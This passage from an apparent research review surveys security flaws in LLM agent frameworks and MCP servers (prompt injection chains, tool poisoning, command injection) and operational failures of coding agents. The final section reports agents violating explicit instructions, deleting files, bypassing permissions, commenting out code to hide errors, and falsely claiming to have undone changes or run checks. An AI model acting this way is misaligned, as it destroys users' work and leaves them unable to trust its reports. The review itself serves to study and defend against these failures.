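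The researchers found no new class of coding mistake in these advisories, but their sample can't rule one out because most security problems never lead to an advisory or a CVE. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) identified 312,868 discussions of security in AI projects on GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, of which fewer than 0.1% had a CVE identifier. Many of these discussions may concern the same flaw or none, but the share with a CVE is small enough that published vulnerabilities may not be typical.

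### Two ways to classify the same flaw

The advisory study used two classifications because each leaves out something important. A CWE label identifies the mistake in the code. The Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list from the software security foundation OWASP, describes how using a language model puts a system at risk.

INCIBE's *CVE-2024-23751* (2024), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's record of the LlamaIndex text-to-SQL flaw, classifies it as CWE-89, SQL injection, with a severity of 9.8. The conventional flaw in LlamaIndex's document search is also SQL injection, so this label does not distinguish the two. In OWASP's terms, the text-to-SQL flaw could be prompt injection, because the user's text manipulates the model. It could also be improper output handling, because the software runs the model's SQL statement unchecked, or excessive agency, if the database account has more permissions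 than it needs. These descriptions are all correct, and each suggests a different place where a developer could intervene.

In the advisory study, two researchers read a random sample of 100 advisories and assigned them categories from OWASP's 2025 list. They assigned more than one category to 37 of the advisories.

| OWASP category | Advisories | Most common CWE label |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 | Operating-system command injection (9) |
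| Excessive agency | 20 | Command injection (8) |
| Prompt injection | 18 | Command injection (5) |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 | None above 3 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 | Resource allocation without limits (5) |
| Improper output handling | 12 | Command injection (4) |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 | Unsafe deserialization (4) |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 | None above 3 |

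Supply chain is the largest category but the least informative. OWASP uses it for risks from compromised models, data, tools or dependencies. Since other software depends on nearly every package in the sample, an ordinary flaw in almost any of them could qualify. The 44 advisories have a wide range of CWE labels, including six for missing authentication.

The categories that involve the model's behaviour say more. Prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency often occur together, because they can be stages of one attack: hostile text influences the model, the software fails to check the reply, and a tool with too much power acts on it. Seven advisories combined all three. Correcting for the overlaps gives the number of advisories with at least one of them:

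$$18 + 12 + 20 - 10 - 10 - 8 + 7 = 29$$

The first three numbers are the totals for each category, the next three are the overlaps between pairs, and the last is the overlap of all three. So about 29% of the sampled advisories involved the model's behaviour in at least one of these ways. This is very close to Shen and colleagues' sample, in which the model's output triggered 28.5% of vulnerabilities. The match is partly luck, because the definitions and projects differ, but it suggests that between a quarter and a third is a reasonable estimate of the share of published flaws in this kind of software that involve the model's behaviour.

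Practitioners rank the risks in the OWASP list, and their order need not match the number of known flaws. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reported that prompt injection is still first in the 2026 edition and improper output handling is last. Yet improper output handling is the category closest to the model-to-tool flaw, the most common cause in Shen and colleagues' study. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported relatively few recorded incidents of prompt injection.

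### What the labels leave out

GitHub's advisories have no field for a model's involvement, so nobody can look up the 29% figure or track it over time. The researchers had to review 133 packages by hand to find out which were built around language models. Their review doesn't show whether a model played a part in a particular flaw, since a package for agents can also have an ordinary bug in its login page. A company that wants to know which of its known vulnerabilities an attacker could reach through a prompt has to read the advisories one by one.

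The CWE list has entries that could help, but few people use them. MITRE, which maintains the list, covers prompt injection in *CWE-1427*. In November 2026, CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page in a Luxembourg vulnerability database, listed only 29 vulnerabilities with that label. The closest match for the model-to-tool flaw is MITRE's *CWE-1426*, improper validation of generative AI output. MITRE discourages applying it to real vulnerabilities, and GCVE's *CWE-1426*, a page in another database, lists just three.

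Part of the difficulty is that common attacks on AI systems are still hard to tell from the weaknesses that make them possible, as MITRE acknowledges in its notes to version 4.20 of the list. The term "prompt injection", for example, describes what the attacker does, but the weakness could be in the prompt, in the missing check on the output or in the tool's permissions. MITRE released version 5.0 in October 2026 with a new structure for recording context and relationships, according to its *News & Events* (2026), but old advisories will keep their labels unless someone revises them.

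Shen and colleagues planned to use the 58 CWE labels in their data, but found that some labels overlapped and others were too narrow, missing or wrong. They instead defined 14 broader types and relabelled all 221 vulnerabilities themselves.

One of the mistakes concerned PandasAI, a library for asking questions about tables of data in ordinary language. NVD's *CVE-2024-23752* describes a component that turned an English description into Python code and ran it, which let attackers run their own code. The CVE record gave the weakness as CWE-862, missing authorization, but Shen and colleagues reclassified the flaw as code injection. GCVE's *CVE-2024-23752* (2024) shows that the record still had the old label when it was last updated in May 2025. GitHub's advisory has both labels, according to Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2024-23752* (2024). A researcher who counts flaws by these labels would therefore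 get different results from different databases.

Merging labels can also change the rankings. Code injection is the most common label in the 295 advisories, with 24 cases, but command injection (22) and operating-system command injection (19) are separate labels, although the second is a form of the first. Together they could cover up to 41 advisories and would probably rank first. Authorization flaws rank third in Shen and colleagues' study but are absent from the advisory study's ten most frequent labels, perhaps partly because CWE splits them across many identifiers.

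### Are these old bugs in new software?

In Shen and colleagues' sample, 139 of 221 vulnerabilities (63%) are not specific to agents, even under the researchers' broad definition of an agent-specific flaw. For example, when an agent's web interface lets a user read someone else's files, the cause and the fix are the same as in any other web application. Developers could prevent many of these flaws with decades-old methods, and the number of flaws suggests that agent projects often neglect basic security.

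The CWE evidence supports the claim less than it seems to. The advisory study found no new class of weakness, but advisory writers choose labels from a list of almost entirely conventional weaknesses. If a model writes a destructive database command and the software runs it, they will probably label the flaw "SQL injection". GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists even prompt injection as a subtype of command injection. Classifying flaws by the final coding mistake makes them look familiar whenever the damage is familiar, regardless of how the attacker caused it.

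The 63 flaws that depend on the model's output have familiar consequences, but they are harder to prevent. Defences against injection have traditionally relied on keeping commands and data apart. A language model receives both as text and can mistake one for the other, and Shen and colleagues point out that models offer no guarantee against this. The model's output is also harder to check than a form on a website. A postcode field has a small set of valid entries, whereas a tool for running code is useful because the code can be almost anything.

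These flaws are also harder to find. Automated security testing often feeds a program many variations of an input and watches for failures. Shen and colleagues note that this is difficult with agents because ordinary language has endless variations and the model may respond differently each time. The share of published vulnerabilities that involve the model may therefore be lower than the true share. It could also be higher, because security researchers find a novel flaw in a famous framework more interesting than another missing permission check.

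## What goes wrong in Model Context Protocol servers?

Most known vulnerabilities in MCP servers are taint-style, meaning untrusted input flows into a sensitive operation such as a command, a file path or a database query. Developers' bug reports mostly describe other problems, such as servers that will not start, mismatched settings and tools that return unusable results. Scans of thousands of servers suggest that the most widespread weakness is accepting connections without checking who is connecting.

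Accounts of what goes wrong in MCP servers differ because they draw on different kinds of evidence. A disclosed vulnerability almost certainly exists, because someone has found and reported it. But disclosures can't show how common a flaw is, because they depend on which servers people examined and what they looked for. Automated scanners can cover most public servers and give a rough idea of frequency, but they match patterns in code, and many matches are harmless. Bug reports show what goes wrong in everyday use but, as with other agent software, reveal little about security.

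### Disclosed vulnerabilities

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 53 vulnerabilities from 45 MCP servers. They found 35 by searching the US National Vulnerability Database for "MCP" in February 2026. The other 18 came from the issue trackers of 100 popular server projects.

Command injection accounts for 27 of the 53 vulnerabilities. The 43 taint-style cases (81.13%) are these 27 plus path traversal, server-side request forgery, code injection and SQL injection. Forty of the 53 vulnerabilities (75.47%) take effect when the host calls a tool, and the other 13 when the server registers its tools with the host. Fixes took 37.3 days on average, and four of the 41 fixes left the flaw exploitable.

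One of the servers, Markdownify, has a tool that converts web pages to a simple text format. The tool barely checked the address it received, so a request could make the server fetch pages from its own private network. In normal use the language model fills in the address, so this is an example of the model-to-tool flaw. But a server receives only the finished request, which doesn't show whether a model or an attacker wrote it. An attacker who can reach the server directly can therefore exploit many of these flaws without a model.

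Command injection accounts for half of these vulnerabilities but only seven of the 221 that Shen and colleagues found in agent projects. One likely reason is that many MCP servers do little more than call existing command-line programs. For example, Anthropic's official server for the version-control program Git passed some arguments to Git commands without checking them properly. Users of such a tool may not realise that it runs commands. Running terminal commands was the main purpose of only 5% of the 1,856 tools that Shi and colleagues examined in the 100 popular projects.

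*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) used almost the same search but ended up with a much smaller dataset. The study started with 119 CVE records and removed 11 duplicate or invalid entries. It then excluded 72 records that did not clearly refer to the protocol, since "MCP" also has meanings in chip packaging and the Linux kernel. It also removed eight that mentioned the protocol only in passing and four that were incomplete or unconfirmed, which left 24. Of these, 11 are in servers, eight in clients and five in software development kits (SDKs), the libraries for building servers and clients.

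| Type of flaw | Shi and colleagues | He and colleagues, all | He and colleagues, servers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| Path traversal | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Unauthorised access | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| DNS rebinding | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Server-side request forgery | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Code injection or remote code execution | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| SQL injection | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 53 | 24 | 11 |

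DNS rebinding lets a malicious web page reach a server that is running on the visitor's own computer.

Two teams started with nearly the same records, but one kept 35 server vulnerabilities and the other kept 11. Their rankings of vulnerability types also differ. Path traversal is the most common type among the 11, and command injection has only two cases. Three of the 11 are in Anthropic's Git server, so that one project has a large effect on the result.

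He et al. write that flaws in clients and SDKs tend to involve access control, stored credentials and similar problems. Their list of cases doesn't really support this, because eight of the 13 are command injection or remote code execution. The cases do show that securing servers is not enough. In Dive, a desktop application that connects to MCP servers, a malicious link could add a new server without adequate confirmation from the user. A flaw in an SDK can also affect every project built with it.

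The team rated 14 of the 24 vulnerabilities as critical and seven as high, a combined 87.5%. They warn that the dataset is small and reflects what people chose to disclose. Even if the 24 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 69% to 96%. That range includes the 74% that Shen and colleagues found for agent projects, so the data don't show that MCP flaws are more severe than flaws in those projects. The data also can't show a trend, because 20 of the records give only the year of disclosure.

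Both teams do agree on the main cause. He and colleagues attribute 18 of their 24 cases (75%) to insufficient input checking, close to the 81% that Shi and colleagues class as taint-style.

### Scans of server code

Scanners help measure how often problems occur, but a match in the code may only show what a server can do. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected listings from six online marketplaces and discarded more than half of the server listings as empty, abandoned or otherwise of little value. This left 8,401 projects (8,060 servers and 341 clients).

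They then searched the servers' code for sensitive functions. About half of the servers (4,095) contained at least one. The most common were functions that make network requests, which appeared in more than 2,700 servers. But a server that looks up the weather has to make network requests, and one that runs tests has to run commands. The search therefore indicates how much damage a compromised server might do, but it doesn't measure how many servers have a flaw.

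Some of the study's figures also conflict. The share of servers with potentially sensitive calls is 11.2% in the introduction but half in the results. The researchers also report that 21.9% of the servers had been inactive for more than a year, although the protocol was less than ten months old when data collection ended.

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan and colleagues (2025) checked 1,899 open-source servers for weaknesses using static analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns in code and text without attempting an attack. Hasan and colleagues found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers and tool poisoning in 5.5%, according to Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*. The reliability of these percentages depends on how often the scanner is wrong.

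*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) covers all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry, a public directory, as of August 2026. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of them and scanned it for 31 patterns in eight classes. The scanner flagged 2,183 of these servers (15.2%), including 1,599 (11.1%) with a finding in a high-severity class.

Kraishan then checked 42 findings from each of the seven classes that had any. Only 165 of the 294 were real, a precision of 0.56. To correct for false alarms, Kraishan multiplied each class's share of servers by that class's precision. If the scanner flags $k$ of $n$ servers and a fraction $\rho$ of the checked findings is real, the corrected share is

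$$\frac{k}{n} \times \rho$$

For command injection, this is 152/14,353 × 7/42, or about 0.18%.

| Class of finding | Servers flagged | Real findings among 42 checked | Corrected share of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access without authentication | 1,373 (9.57%) | 30 | 6.83% |
| Dependencies without a fixed version | 425 (2.96%) | 39 | 2.75% |
| Unchecked outgoing requests | 191 (1.33%) | 30 | 0.95% |
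| Command or code injection | 152 (1.06%) | 7 | 0.18% |
| Credentials stored or handled unsafely | 99 (0.69%) | 16 | 0.26% |
| Caller's credentials passed to another service | 98 (0.68%) | 33 | 0.54% |
| Overly broad permissions | 127 (0.88%) | 10 | 0.21% |
| Tool poisoning | 0 | – | – |

The scanner was most reliable for problems that can be identified from a single line of code, such as a dependency with no version number. It was least reliable for command injection, where a line is dangerous only if untrusted input can reach it from elsewhere in the program. After correction for false alarms, about 7.6% of servers have a high-severity problem. This is close to the 7.2% from Hasan and colleagues, but the two scanners checked for different things, and Kraishan warns against comparing scanner results that haven't been corrected for false alarms.

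The corrected figures are probably too low, because they do not include problems that the scanner missed. Kraishan read 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing and discovered real problems in two. If those 120 were typical, about 4,000 of the 248,817 files scanned would contain a missed problem, nearly as many as the scanner's 4,719 findings, which include false positives. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but the true total could be much higher. One person did all the checking, so it is unknown whether others would have agreed.

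Command injection makes up half of the vulnerabilities in Shi and colleagues' sample but appears in well under 1% of servers in the scan. Both results can be right. Security researchers look for command injection because it can give an attacker control of a computer, and they are less likely to request a CVE for a server that lacks a login. Pattern matching is also a poor way to find command injection, so the scan may have missed cases. Even if command injection is rare, its severity matters when a developer decides what to fix first.

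### Tool poisoning

In a tool poisoning attack, a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the language model, such as to include private data in its requests. Users usually don't see the full description while an agent is working, and five of the seven clients that Huang and colleagues tested did not check descriptions for malicious instructions.

Unlike most of the flaws above, tool poisoning is normally deliberate. Poisoned tools indicate hostile servers, so counting them together with programming mistakes would mix two different problems.

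The 5.5% from Hasan and colleagues needs particular caution because static analysis can find wording that looks like an instruction to a model, but can't establish that the author meant harm or that a model would obey. Harmless text can look similar. For example, Kraishan had to add rules to stop the scanner from flagging descriptions that warn the model against following instructions in other text.

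With those rules, Kraishan found no tool poisoning. The study gives an upper limit of 0.027% of servers, calculated from all 14,353. But the scanner could check only the descriptions it extracted, which came from 4,238 code repositories. Calculated from that smaller number, the limit is about 0.09%, still far below 5.5%. Neither limit covers disguised instructions, which the scanner would miss. Obvious tool poisoning therefore seems to be rare in the official registry, but nobody knows how common the subtle kind is. Kraishan suggests that published figures for MCP weaknesses may differ as much because of the scanners as because of the servers.

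### Servers that change under the same name

A scan or security review covers a server as it was on one day. Some researchers worry about a "rug pull", in which a harmless server gains users' trust and later becomes malicious. Kraishan studied how much servers change by comparing successive versions of the 8,900 servers in the registry that had more than one version.

Of these servers, 51.1% had changed their description, their software packages or the internet address at which they run. In 40.6%, at least one change was "silent", meaning that the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed. Any rewritten description counts, even if the author only corrected a typo. Description changes affected 36.4% of the servers and probably account for most of the silent changes.

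A smaller group, 370 servers (4.2%), matters more for security. These servers kept their names but moved to a different host, so requests from existing users would go to another computer. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine, such as a developer switching hosting companies. But a takeover would look the same in the registry, and the protocol does not notify users of either kind of change.

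The registry also does not record the definitions of a server's tools. A developer could change what a tool does without leaving a trace there, so the figures may miss the most important changes. A client could reduce the risk by storing a server's address and package contents when the user first approves it and requesting approval again if either changes.

Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity scanner finding. Kraishan suggests that both may be signs of a less careful development process. Project size could also explain the link, because larger projects had more findings and may change more often, and the comparison did not adjust for size. The number of stars had almost no correlation with the number of findings, so popularity was little help in picking safe servers.

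### Ordinary faults

Two teams have classified the faults that developers report in MCP servers, and their main categories look quite different. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) draws on 473 active projects, in any programming language, from two public lists. The team selected the 200 with the most bug-related issues and code changes, then read 2,016 discussions and confirmed 833 faults. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 279 projects that use the protocol's Python SDK. Its team used a language model to pick out bug reports, then grouped these by topic to identify 407 issues related to MCP.

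Owotogbe and colleagues sorted faults by the part of the server's behaviour that went wrong. The largest of their 11 categories are tools (23.0%), data formats (17.6%) and stored state and configuration (17.2%). Taraghi and colleagues sorted by where in the system a fault arises or where developers fix it:

- between the server and its tools (31.74%)
- between the server and the host (28.64%)
- in the server's own setup and environment (27.45%)
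- in the documentation (6.92%)
- in general programming (5.25%)

Much of the difference comes from whether each team counted setup problems. Owotogbe and colleagues excluded 489 discussions about building the software or setting up its environment. Taraghi and colleagues included such problems, and missing or incompatible software packages are one of their largest groups, with 49 issues. Someone installing a server for the first time will probably recognise more of the problems in Taraghi and colleagues' list, while Owotogbe and colleagues' list is more useful for testing a server that already runs.

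Both studies suggest that most bugs in these projects have little to do with the protocol. Of the 3,282 bug reports Taraghi and colleagues collected, only 407 (12%) concerned MCP. Owotogbe and colleagues checked 100 candidates before their final filtering and found that 80 were general programming problems.

Security is a small part of both classifications. Taraghi and colleagues assigned only one issue to unsafe handling of input in prompts or tool settings, and found 20 problems with permissions and logins. Many permission and login faults block legitimate users rather than let attackers in.

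A fault is particularly hard to notice when the server returns a wrong answer that looks valid. Owotogbe and colleagues found servers that reported success when the operation had failed. Taraghi and colleagues describe five issues in which a tool recorded an operation as successful but did not produce the intended result. In Basic Memory, a server for storing notes, the server mishandled underscores in addresses, so some searches returned nothing even though matching notes existed.

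An agent may continue after an empty result that a person might suspect is wrong. For example, if a server wrongly reports that it has backed up a folder, an agent that then deletes the original can destroy the only copy, even though every message followed the protocol. Neither team measured how often such wrong answers occur, and bug reports probably miss many of them.

Both teams also surveyed developers. Of the 55 who responded to Owotogbe and colleagues, 73% had encountered faults in running tools and 67% in how results were returned. Taraghi and colleagues surveyed 41 developers, and about two thirds of those asked about handling tool responses had encountered faults there, the highest share for any fault type. Both surveys suggest that faults in tool results are common, which is less apparent from the issue trackers. In the second study, only 18 issues concerned tool responses, compared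 with 63 about calling or running tools.

The surveys show that developers recognise these faults, but they don't establish how common the faults are. Fewer than 5% of the roughly 1,200 people invited to the first survey replied. According to its summary, respondents had experienced an average of 20 of the 27 fault types, but the detailed results suggest an average closer to 12. The 20 may be out of the 45 items in the original questionnaire.

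### Repositories and deployed servers

All of these scans and classifications examine code in repositories, but a deployed server's security also depends on its settings and where it runs. The same program may be safe on a laptop that nobody else can reach but dangerous on the open internet. Code without a login check may also run behind a company's own access controls.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched for MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026, confirmed 640 and examined 414 in detail. Of these, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth, a standard way for users to grant an application access without giving it their password.

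Some of the 91.8% used other protection, such as a fixed access key. In the only round of measurements that recorded open access, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without credentials. This may be harmless if a server only provides public information, such as a product's documentation.

The way Padilla selected servers also raises both percentages. Padilla excluded servers from the detailed tests if they refused the first connection without a login. This removed many of the servers with working authentication, so the results can't be applied to all MCP servers on the internet.

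Deployed servers can also disappear quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) did not respond as MCP servers three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review. It may also reflect temporary outages or short-lived experiments, and the measurements don't show which of these explanations apply.

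## Which safety failures occur without an attacker?

Coding agents in ordinary use most often cause harm by breaking explicit instructions, deleting files or code, or exceeding their permissions. These are the three largest groups among the 547 operational safety failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed in the issue trackers of coding models and tools. A study's failure count depends on whether researchers attribute the harm to the model, the software around it (the harness) or the user's settings, and often more than one contributed.

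### What goes wrong in coding tools

Al Hasan and Biswas drew their first list of failure types from 185 research papers that describe how code-writing models fail, selected from 68,816 they screened. The first author then extended the list while reading 118 GitHub issues, and trained two other annotators on 100 issues. On test sets of 30 and 39 issues, the annotators' labels matched the first author's with kappas of 0.93 and 1.00. The final taxonomy has 33 failure types in seven groups, and one incident can have several types.

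| Most common types | What the agent does | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint or instruction violation | Ignores an explicit instruction | 221 (40.4%) |
| Destructive operation | Permanently deletes data, code or system files without authorisation | 134 (24.5%) |
| Authorization bypass | Gets past an access rule or permission boundary | 100 (18.3%) |
| Contextual forgetting | Loses track of earlier work or instructions | 89 (16.3%) |
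| Deception | Reports an action with no sign of having done it | 86 (15.7%) |
| Fabrication | Produces false evidence, such as an invented test log | 53 (9.7%) |
| False assurance | Presents unsafe or unchecked work as sound | 50 (9.1%) |
| Secrets leakage | Exposes passwords, keys or other sensitive data | 44 (8.0%) |
| Insecure practices | Writes working code with a security weakness | 41 (7.5%) |

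"Deception" and "fabrication" describe the agent's output here, and the researchers make no claim about intent. These two labels and "false assurance" cover at most 189 incidents (35%), because some incidents may have more than one of the three.

None of the 185 papers dealt with destructive operations or authorization bypass, and only two dealt with constraint violations. Ten papers dealt with copyright violation, which accounted for only one incident. The researchers conclude that academic work has neglected the problems users encounter. That seems right for deleted files, but users would rarely notice copyright problems, so issue trackers are a poor guide to how often they occur.

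On the researchers' five-point severity scale, 150 incidents were critical and 176 were high, together 60% of the total. Critical means immediate and irreversible harm, while high means severe damage that takes a lot of manual work to repair. The most common consequence was a system that stopped working properly (411 incidents), followed by data loss (170), a security breach (101) and financial loss (48). In one case of financial loss, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for 35 MB of data. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month, and the developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400.

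The researchers also conclude that autonomous agents "rarely fail safely". A collection of safety failures can't show this, because an agent that stops and asks for help gives nobody a reason to file a report. More than 65% of the incidents happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration, but these may also be the jobs people give agents most often. The researchers accept this second point and say their figures are not failure rates for each kind of task.

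They also labelled what contributed to each incident, again allowing several answers:

- The agent put its main task ahead of the user's restrictions (244 incidents, 44.6%).
- It treated sensitive files or credentials like any others (141, 25.8%).
- It relied on false information about the project (136, 24.9%).
- It set up a tool or service without checking the environment (134, 24.5%).
- It took a shortcut that removed an error message but not the error (122, 22.3%).
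- It lost access to earlier information, often in a long session (105, 19.2%).

These labels are less certain than the failure types, because public issues rarely include a record of what happened inside the agent. Some of the evidence is the agent's own explanation. In one issue, an agent that had disabled code to remove type errors later wrote that it had been "taking shortcuts by commenting out code". The disabled code is good evidence of what happened, but the explanation is weaker evidence of why, since a model writes such text afterwards, usually in reply to a complaint, and it may not match the actual cause.

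### One issue in detail

Issue 8549 in the Claude Code tracker describes a September 2025 session with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that combined several of these failures. A developer asked the agent to patch a live application on Cloudflare Workers, a service for running programs on Cloudflare's servers, and told it, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code."

According to the developer, the agent changed an existing configuration file anyway, and the application would not start. When the developer objected, the agent replied that it had undone the change and that a comparison of file versions showed no differences, but the change was still there. The agent had also added a software library without checking that it worked on Cloudflare Workers. This crashed the live application, and the developer had to urgently restore an earlier version. The developer reported losing several hours to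 these problems.

Al Hasan and Biswas use the configuration change as an example of a constraint violation and the false report of undoing it as an example of deception. The instruction may have been ambiguous, since a configuration file arguably isn't "code", but that would not excuse the false report.

The model made mistakes here, but better software could have limited the damage. An instruction in a prompt is only text that the harness passes to the model. If the developer could have set the same restriction as a rule in the harness, the harness could have blocked edits to existing files. It could also have checked the files before displaying the agent's claim to have restored them. The developer's settings may also have contributed, because the agent pushed code without the developer's review, but the published excerpts don't show what permissions it had.

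### Damaged files and approval prompts

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing their file access. Most (205) are GitHub issues, and the rest come from social media, forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). Some of the Claude Code incidents may also be among the 547 above.

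Zhong and colleagues classify 158 of the 290 cases as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits that demonstrate an attack, and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. The 158 incidents are the closest match to operational safety failures, although some may also involve attackers.

The damage figures combine the incidents and the exploits, excluding cases where the details are unknown. Agents overwrote or corrupted files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. The share of leaks is probably lower among accidents alone, because attackers often aim to steal credentials. In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project folder, to system files, personal files or secrets. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. Another deleted files it was supposed to archive.

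The damage was at least partly permanent in 40% of the cases where the outcome is known. In another 29% it took substantial effort to repair, and in 31% it was easy to repair, for instance with version control. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so users can't rely on it to alert them.

Most harnesses try to prevent such damage by asking the user to approve actions. A session can produce hundreds of requests, and many are hard to judge. For example, a request to run a script may show the script's name but not which files it will change. Some users stop reading the requests, and others turn on a setting, nicknamed "YOLO mode", that approves everything. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, and uninformative requests contributed to 31.

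A sandbox limits the files that a command can reach, but it often blocks legitimate work such as running tests or building a program. In the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user describes turning on full access because the sandbox made it hard for Codex to create files, and then losing about 240 GB of data. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, after which the agent deleted 90% of the project.

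Default protections also differ between products. In the versions that Zhong and colleagues compared, the built-in file tools of Codex, Cursor and OpenCode could edit anything in the project without the user's approval, while those of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot needed approval first.

Users may have to choose between giving agents broad access and handling constant requests partly because of how current harnesses work. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and lets the agent undo its own mistakes. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the system held the changes from the other three for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. These were small tests by the system's designers. No such system can take back a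 leaked password, so agents still need the user's permission to read sensitive files.

### Bugs that depend on the model's response

An agent-reactive bug appears only when the model responds in a certain way and the harness handles that response badly. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* looks for such bugs in Codex, Gemini CLI, LangChain and CrewAI. Its filters left 3,037 of 32,373 issues, and two authors identified 255 of these (8.4%) as agent-reactive bugs.

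The share ranges from 7.5% for Gemini CLI to 11.0% for CrewAI, but the projects are not directly comparable. A LangChain issue needed both a linked pull request and comments from at least three people other than its author to pass the last filter, while either was enough for Codex and Gemini CLI. The two authors divided 95% of the issues between them, so one person made the initial decision on most issues.

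The most common symptom was a silent error (108 bugs, 42%), in which the agent seems to work normally but produces a wrong result. Crashes came next (71), then error messages in place of a normal reply (34), loops in which the agent repeats a failed action (33) and hangs (9). The table shows what the model did to trigger the bugs and how the developers responded.

| Model behaviour | Bugs | Silent errors | Developers changed the harness | Developers blamed the model |
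|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores task instructions | 67 | 54 | 11 | 22 |
| Gives a tool unexpected input values | 62 | 9 | 22 | 5 |
| Replies in the wrong format | 49 | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| Takes a valid action that the harness can't manage | 23 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Makes false claims about what it did or found | 20 | 18 | 1 | 5 |
| Returns an empty reply | 12 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Exceeds the space for conversation history | 11 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
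| Uses a tool or input name that doesn't exist | 11 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 255 | 108 | 62 | 39 |

The researchers did not sort the bugs by whether they affect safety. Ignored instructions and false claims are the most clearly related to safety, since they resemble the constraint violations and deception in coding tools. They account for 87 bugs, of which 72 were silent. In one Codex issue, the agent described checks it had made in a web browser, but it had no access to the browser and had never run the checks. Not all 87 bugs are safety failures. In one LangChain case, the model was supposed to answer yes or no but used other words.

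Unexpected input to a tool matters for safety when the tool can change something. In a Gemini CLI issue, the model wrote a description of a code change, and the terminal interpreted part of the text as a command. The only reported result was some missing words, but the flaw is of the same class as the model-to-tool vulnerabilities in agent frameworks, and it occurred without an attacker. Losing conversation history can also be dangerous if the missing part contained a restriction. Most crashes and hangs are less serious, and a crash can be the safer outcome if it stops a faulty action.

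The harness strongly affects which failure a model's mistake causes. Among bugs where a model gave a tool unexpected input, 11 of 12 in LangChain ended in a crash, while 13 of 29 in Gemini CLI led to a loop because its harness often returned the error to the model for another try.

### Software bug, model error or user's choice?

In July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in Codex. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* mentions one developer who lost nearly everything on a Mac. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said this usually happened when the user had turned on full access without the sandbox or an automatic review of risky actions. In these cases, the model tried to change the setting for the user's home folder to create a temporary folder, and deleted the home folder by mistake.

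The user's setting, the model's error and the lack of a further safeguard were probably all necessary for the damage. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reports that OpenAI planned to address all three by changing the model's standing instructions, steering users towards safer settings and adding safeguards to the harness. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI thinks such deletions should not happen even when users choose unprotected mode.

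Zhong and colleagues allow for several causes in each of their 290 reports. The harness contributed to 218 (75%), the model to 168 (58%) and the user to 105 (36%). These add up to far more than 290, and at least 96 reports must involve both the model and the harness:

$$218 + 168 - 290 = 96$$

The 218 failures attributed to the harness software include reports in which the model or the user may also have contributed. Counting only failures caused by the software alone would reduce the total to between 17 and 122, assuming every report has at least one cause. The total may also reflect a broad definition of software causes, which includes rigid permission rules and inadequate safeguards. The researchers were designing a software remedy, and a maintainer might regard many of the same cases as missing features.

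Users and developers also disagree about agent-reactive bugs. Users proposed a change to the harness or complained about it in 66% of the 255 cases, but developers changed the harness in only 24%. In another 15%, developers said the problem lay with the model, and in the rest they took no clear position or did not respond. In one Codex issue, the agent had overwritten a user's changes to a file. The user suggested that Codex check whether a file had changed before editing it. An OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

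Even a merged fix to the harness does not prove that the harness was at fault, because developers may add a check when retraining the model would take longer. Developers may also blame the model because they have no practical way to fix the harness.

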